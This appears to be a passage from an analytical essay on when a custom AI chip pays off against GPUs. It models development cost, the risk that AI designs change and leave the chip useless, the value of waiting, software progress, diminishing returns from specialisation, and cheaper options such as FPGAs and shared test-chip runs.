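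Newer estimates of F vary about tenfold. SemiAnalysis has worked with start-ups that made chips on a 7-nanometre process for $50–75 million, including software. At $60 million, the company in the first example would need to spend only $67 million a year on computing for a custom chip to pay for itself. *OpenAI readies first custom chip design in 2025* estimates hundreds of millions of dollars for a large project, and says supporting software and peripherals could double that. F also rises if the first chips don't work and the company has to repeat the tape-out. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC* (2025) gives tens of millions of dollars and about six months for a typical tape-out.

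### The chance that the chip still fits

So far the calculation assumes that the company's AI design will suit the chip for its whole life. Let q be the chance that it does, averaged over the years of planned use. The condition becomes

a × C × (1 − 1/g) × L × q > F

Suppose each year brings a 20% chance that AI designs change and make the chip useless. The chip takes two years to develop, and the company plans to use it for three. The AI design it serves has a 51% chance of lasting to the end of the first year of use (0.8³), 41% to the end of the second and 33% to the end of the third. On average q is 0.42, so for the chip to pay, the company has to spend $1.33 billion a year on computing instead of $556 million. If it could develop the chip in one year, $1.07 billion would be enough.

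The same calculation can help a company choose between a flexible chip and a narrow one. Ignoring development time, suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computing and can move 60% of it to either chip. If the flexible chip is twice as cost-efficient as a GPU and has a 95% chance of remaining useful each year, it saves an average of $813 million over three years. If the narrow chip is ten times as cost-efficient as a GPU but has only a 50% chance of remaining useful each year, it saves an average of $473 million. If each chip costs $500 million to develop, only the flexible one saves more than it costs.

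These survival rates are invented, and nobody can measure them accurately in advance. The risk depends at least as much on what a team builds into its chip as on how fast AI designs change. The TPU's circuits remained useful after AI moved from recurrent networks to transformers, while Etched gave up its plan for a transformer-only chip when transformers were still dominant.

### When a chip gets the job done sooner

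A team looking for human-level AI may care more about time than money. Let T be the number of years its work would take on present hardware, d the years until the chip arrives, and g the chip's speedup for the whole job, after allowing for Amdahl's law. If the team does nothing until the chip arrives, it finishes after d + T/g years. That is earlier than T only if

T > d × g / (g − 1)

If a team waits two years for a custom chip before starting a job, a chip 10 times as fast as GPUs saves time only if the job would take more than 2.2 years on GPUs, and a chip twice as fast only if it would take more than four. If the team works on GPUs while it waits, the chip saves time on any job that would take more than two years on GPUs alone, but the team has to pay for both the GPUs and the chip.

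Ordinary hardware also improves during the wait. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper by astronomers, asked when it is better to go to the beach and buy a faster computer later. They assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that takes N months on today's computer then finishes, after a wait of s months, at

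s + N × 2^(−s/18)

A longer wait shortens the computation but delays its start. The two effects balance when the remaining computation takes 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. A shorter job finishes soonest if it starts at once. For a longer job that would take N months if started now, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months. For example, waiting a year and then computing for 26 months finishes a 41.2-month job about three months earlier than starting immediately.

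*Computational Asteroseismology* cites this rule and describes a computer that astronomers built from many ordinary processors for one line of research. Processor speeds quadrupled soon after they finished it, and 16 new processors could have matched the whole machine. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument for waiting but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

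The performance per dollar of AI chips now grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, even though each new chip costs more. Epoch AI reports that the release price of Nvidia's flagship rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022. With performance per dollar growing at that rate, the 26 months become 30. If software also becomes three times as efficient each year, they shrink to eight, close to the nine months that Epoch AI gives as the longest sensible training run.

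The rule applies to a job of known size. Researchers who are looking for an AI design don't know how much computing they will need, and they use each year's results to choose the next year's experiments. If they spent a year waiting, they would learn nothing that year.

A custom chip has to beat the GPUs on sale when it arrives. In two years, those GPUs will be about 2.2 times as cost-efficient as today's. A custom chip that is 10 times as cost-efficient as today's GPU will then be only about 4.5 times as cost-efficient as its competitors, and one that is twice as cost-efficient as today's GPU will already be behind. Designers can improve the custom chip by using the newest manufacturing process too, but that raises F.

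Special chips need a smaller speed advantage to be worthwhile when general processors improve slowly. A 2021 article by Thompson and Spanuth, which Andrews uses for a university lecture in *The Decline of GPT's and Feasibility of Specialization*, studied the shift from general to special processors. *Specialized processors are seemingly overtaking general purpose chips*, a forum discussion of their findings, quotes an example with a market of about 83,000 processors. A special processor for that market had to be 100 times as fast to be worthwhile between 2000 and 2004, but only twice as fast between 2008 and 2013. These figures compare special processors with CPUs. GPUs have since improved much faster at AI, which has made it harder for custom chips to compete with them.

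### Chips compared with better software

If the algorithmic efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, a 10-fold chip is worth about 27 months of software progress, because a factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings. Estimates of the software rate differ widely, so the equivalent time does too:

| Software gain per year | 2-fold chip | 10-fold chip | 100-fold chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 18 months | 59 months | 118 months |
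| 2.8× (doubling every eight months) | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 10× | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |

A team can normally get both gains. If the chip can run the new software, a 10-fold improvement from the chip and an 8-fold improvement from the software together make the same budget go 80 times as far.

The gains from a faster chip and a better algorithm overlap when both reduce the same part of the work. Suppose a program spends 80% of its time multiplying matrices. A chip that does this 10 times as fast speeds up the program by a factor of 3.6. An algorithm that needs half as many multiplications speeds up the program by a factor of 1.7. Multiplying the two speedups gives 6, but together they achieve only 4.2, because the other work still takes a fifth of the original time.

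A custom chip can also block the software gain altogether. Suppose a team orders a chip that is 10 times as cost-efficient as today's GPUs but can run only today's AI design. It arrives in two years, and by then software has become eight times as efficient, but only on GPUs. The newest GPUs with the better software are 18 times as cost-efficient as today's GPUs with today's software, so the chip is behind on the day it arrives. It is slightly ahead of today's GPUs running the better software, but that lead will last less than three months.

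Most chips fall between these extremes. Better training text works on nearly any chip, for instance, while a new form of attention may not. Let b be the share of software doublings that a chip can use. If software doubles in efficiency every eight months, an old GPU with new software overtakes the chip after

8 × log₂(g) / (1 − b) months

counted from the moment the team fixes the chip's design. For a 10-fold chip, that is 27 months if it can use none of the software gains, 53 if it can use half and 106 if it can use three-quarters. The Taalas HC1, with one model's weights in its circuits, has a b close to zero. Jalapeño's is probably much higher, since programmers got DeepSeek's compressed attention to run on it within two months.

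### Diminishing returns from specialisation

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) found in *The Accelerator Wall* that a company's later custom chips are usually smaller steps forward than its first. They used data on more than 2,600 processors to estimate how fast a chip should be, given its size, power limit and transistor quality. Dividing a chip's actual performance by this estimate shows how much its designers added.

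Bitcoin mining is close to an ideal job for a custom chip, because miners compute the same fixed function over and over. Mining chips became 510 times as fast for their area in about three and a half years, but better transistors account for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7. The earlier switch from CPUs to custom chips gave the big gain from specialisation, a factor of roughly 1,000 by Fuchs and Wentzlaff's figures. In video games, GPUs became up to 16 times as fast, with better design contributing a factor of at most 1.6.

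Neural networks were a younger field, so designers had more left to discover. On FPGAs, better designs alone made two image-recognition networks up to six times as fast. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off as the field matured. They projected that neural networks on FPGAs would speed up by only another 2 to 3.4 times once transistors stopped shrinking, which the industry then expected to happen at 5 nanometres.

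The industry has since gone past that point. Wong and colleagues describe an AMD accelerator made on 2- and 3-nanometre processes. Nvidia's GPUs are a stronger objection, because better manufacturing explains little of the 5,000-fold gain Dally described. Design mattered far more for them than for Bitcoin chips. (The two splits aren't directly comparable, because Dally counts larger chips separately from better manufacturing, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff include chip size in the physical gains.) But much of Nvidia's gain is hard to repeat. For instance, numbers are already down to 4 bits, so at most three more bits can be removed.

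An article by SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, identifies two limits on improving custom chips. If the calculation is fixed, there is little left to improve once somebody has built a reasonable chip for it. If the calculation gains mainly from more parallel units, further gains depend on getting more transistors. Both limits apply to matrix multiplication to some degree, so a custom chip programme may have to spend F again every few years largely to keep up with GPUs, which also benefit from more transistors.

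This helps the case for waiting. The large gain from specialisation is mostly a single jump, and a team that builds its first chip after its prototype works can still get that gain, while knowing better what to put in the circuits.

### What it is worth to wait

A team that waits keeps the option of ordering the chip later, when it knows more. Suppose a year of research will show whether an AI design is going to last. Let V be the chip's total savings if the design lasts, and w what the team loses by getting the chip a year later. Ordering now is worth q × V − F on average. If the team waits, it pays for the chip only when the design turns out well, so waiting is worth q × (V − w − F). Waiting is better if

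(1 − q) × F > q × w

The left side is the money the team can expect to save by not building a useless chip. The right side is the expected cost of the delay. With F = $500 million, waiting for a year is better in these cases:

| Chance that the design lasts (q) | Waiting is better if a year's delay costs less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5 billion |
| 50% | $500 million |
| 90% | $56 million |

For a team that hasn't found its AI design yet, q is low because the chip would have to fit something unknown, so the team would need a very good reason to hurry. People who favour early hardware can answer that the chip might help the team find the design. If so, w includes a year's delay to the discovery, which could matter far more than the lost savings. But the chip would have to speed up experiments on many different designs, and GPUs already do this fairly well.

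The result reverses for a company with a huge inference business. If a chip that does twice as much computing per dollar handled 60% of a $40 billion computing budget, it would save $12 billion a year once enough of the chips were in place. With w that high, ordering at once is better even if the design has only a 5% chance of lasting. Anthropic's w is probably much smaller, because it already uses custom chips from Google and Amazon and would gain less by replacing them. Still, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the company was only considering its own chip in April 2026 but was planning one by August.

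Competition raises w further, because a rival with cheaper computing can cut its prices or serve better models. Wong and colleagues write that even a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars, and that a year's delay can ruin a project in a market where performance doubles every few years. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists Meta, ByteDance and Fujitsu among the confirmed customers of Broadcom's custom-chip business.

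Shorter chip design cycles also reduce the value of waiting, although a team that waits gets its chip sooner too. If an AI design has an 80% chance of lasting each year, it has a 64% chance of surviving a two-year chip development period and an 80% chance of surviving a one-year one. With the shorter period, ordering early becomes better once delay costs more than $125 million, down from $281 million. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reports a cycle of nine months from design to tape-out, but few teams can yet count on one that short.

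### Between a GPU and a custom chip

A team can use an FPGA to gain some of the benefits of special hardware without risking all of F. It can try a circuit, measure it and change it the next day. Designers got a sixfold gain from FPGAs for image recognition, which would have required several tape-outs with custom chips. The finished FPGA may still be slower than a GPU, as Google found before it built the TPU, so FPGAs are often more useful for learning what to build than for running the workload.

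Programmable accelerators have special circuits for common operations, but software controls how they are combined. *Pushing the Limits of Accelerator Efficiency While Retaining Programmability* proposed this approach as an alternative to chips for a single field. According to Fuchs and Wentzlaff, the approach reduces specialisation to five general principles, such as doing many steps at once and reusing data, that can benefit many different algorithms. The TPU is a successful example. A programmable accelerator still needs a tape-out and its own compiler, so it lowers the risk of obsolescence much more than it lowers F.

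Customers who need only small test chips can cut the cost of masks by sharing one set in a shuttle run. Tekmos' *Reducing the ASIC NRE* explains that a mask typically exposes an area of 20 by 20 millimetres, which the factory can divide into 16 squares of 5 by 5 millimetres. If 16 customers share a $5.7 million set equally, each pays about $360,000.

A square of that size has about 1/32 of the area of the largest GPU in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's study. It has room for a new kind of multiplier or a few cores, so a team can check that they work and measure their energy use. It can't hold enough memory and cores to run a large model at full speed, and the team still has to pay engineers to design and verify the circuits. But if a team suspects its AI design needs unusual hardware, a test chip and a simulation of the full-sized machine can together provide real evidence for well under the price of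 a finished product.
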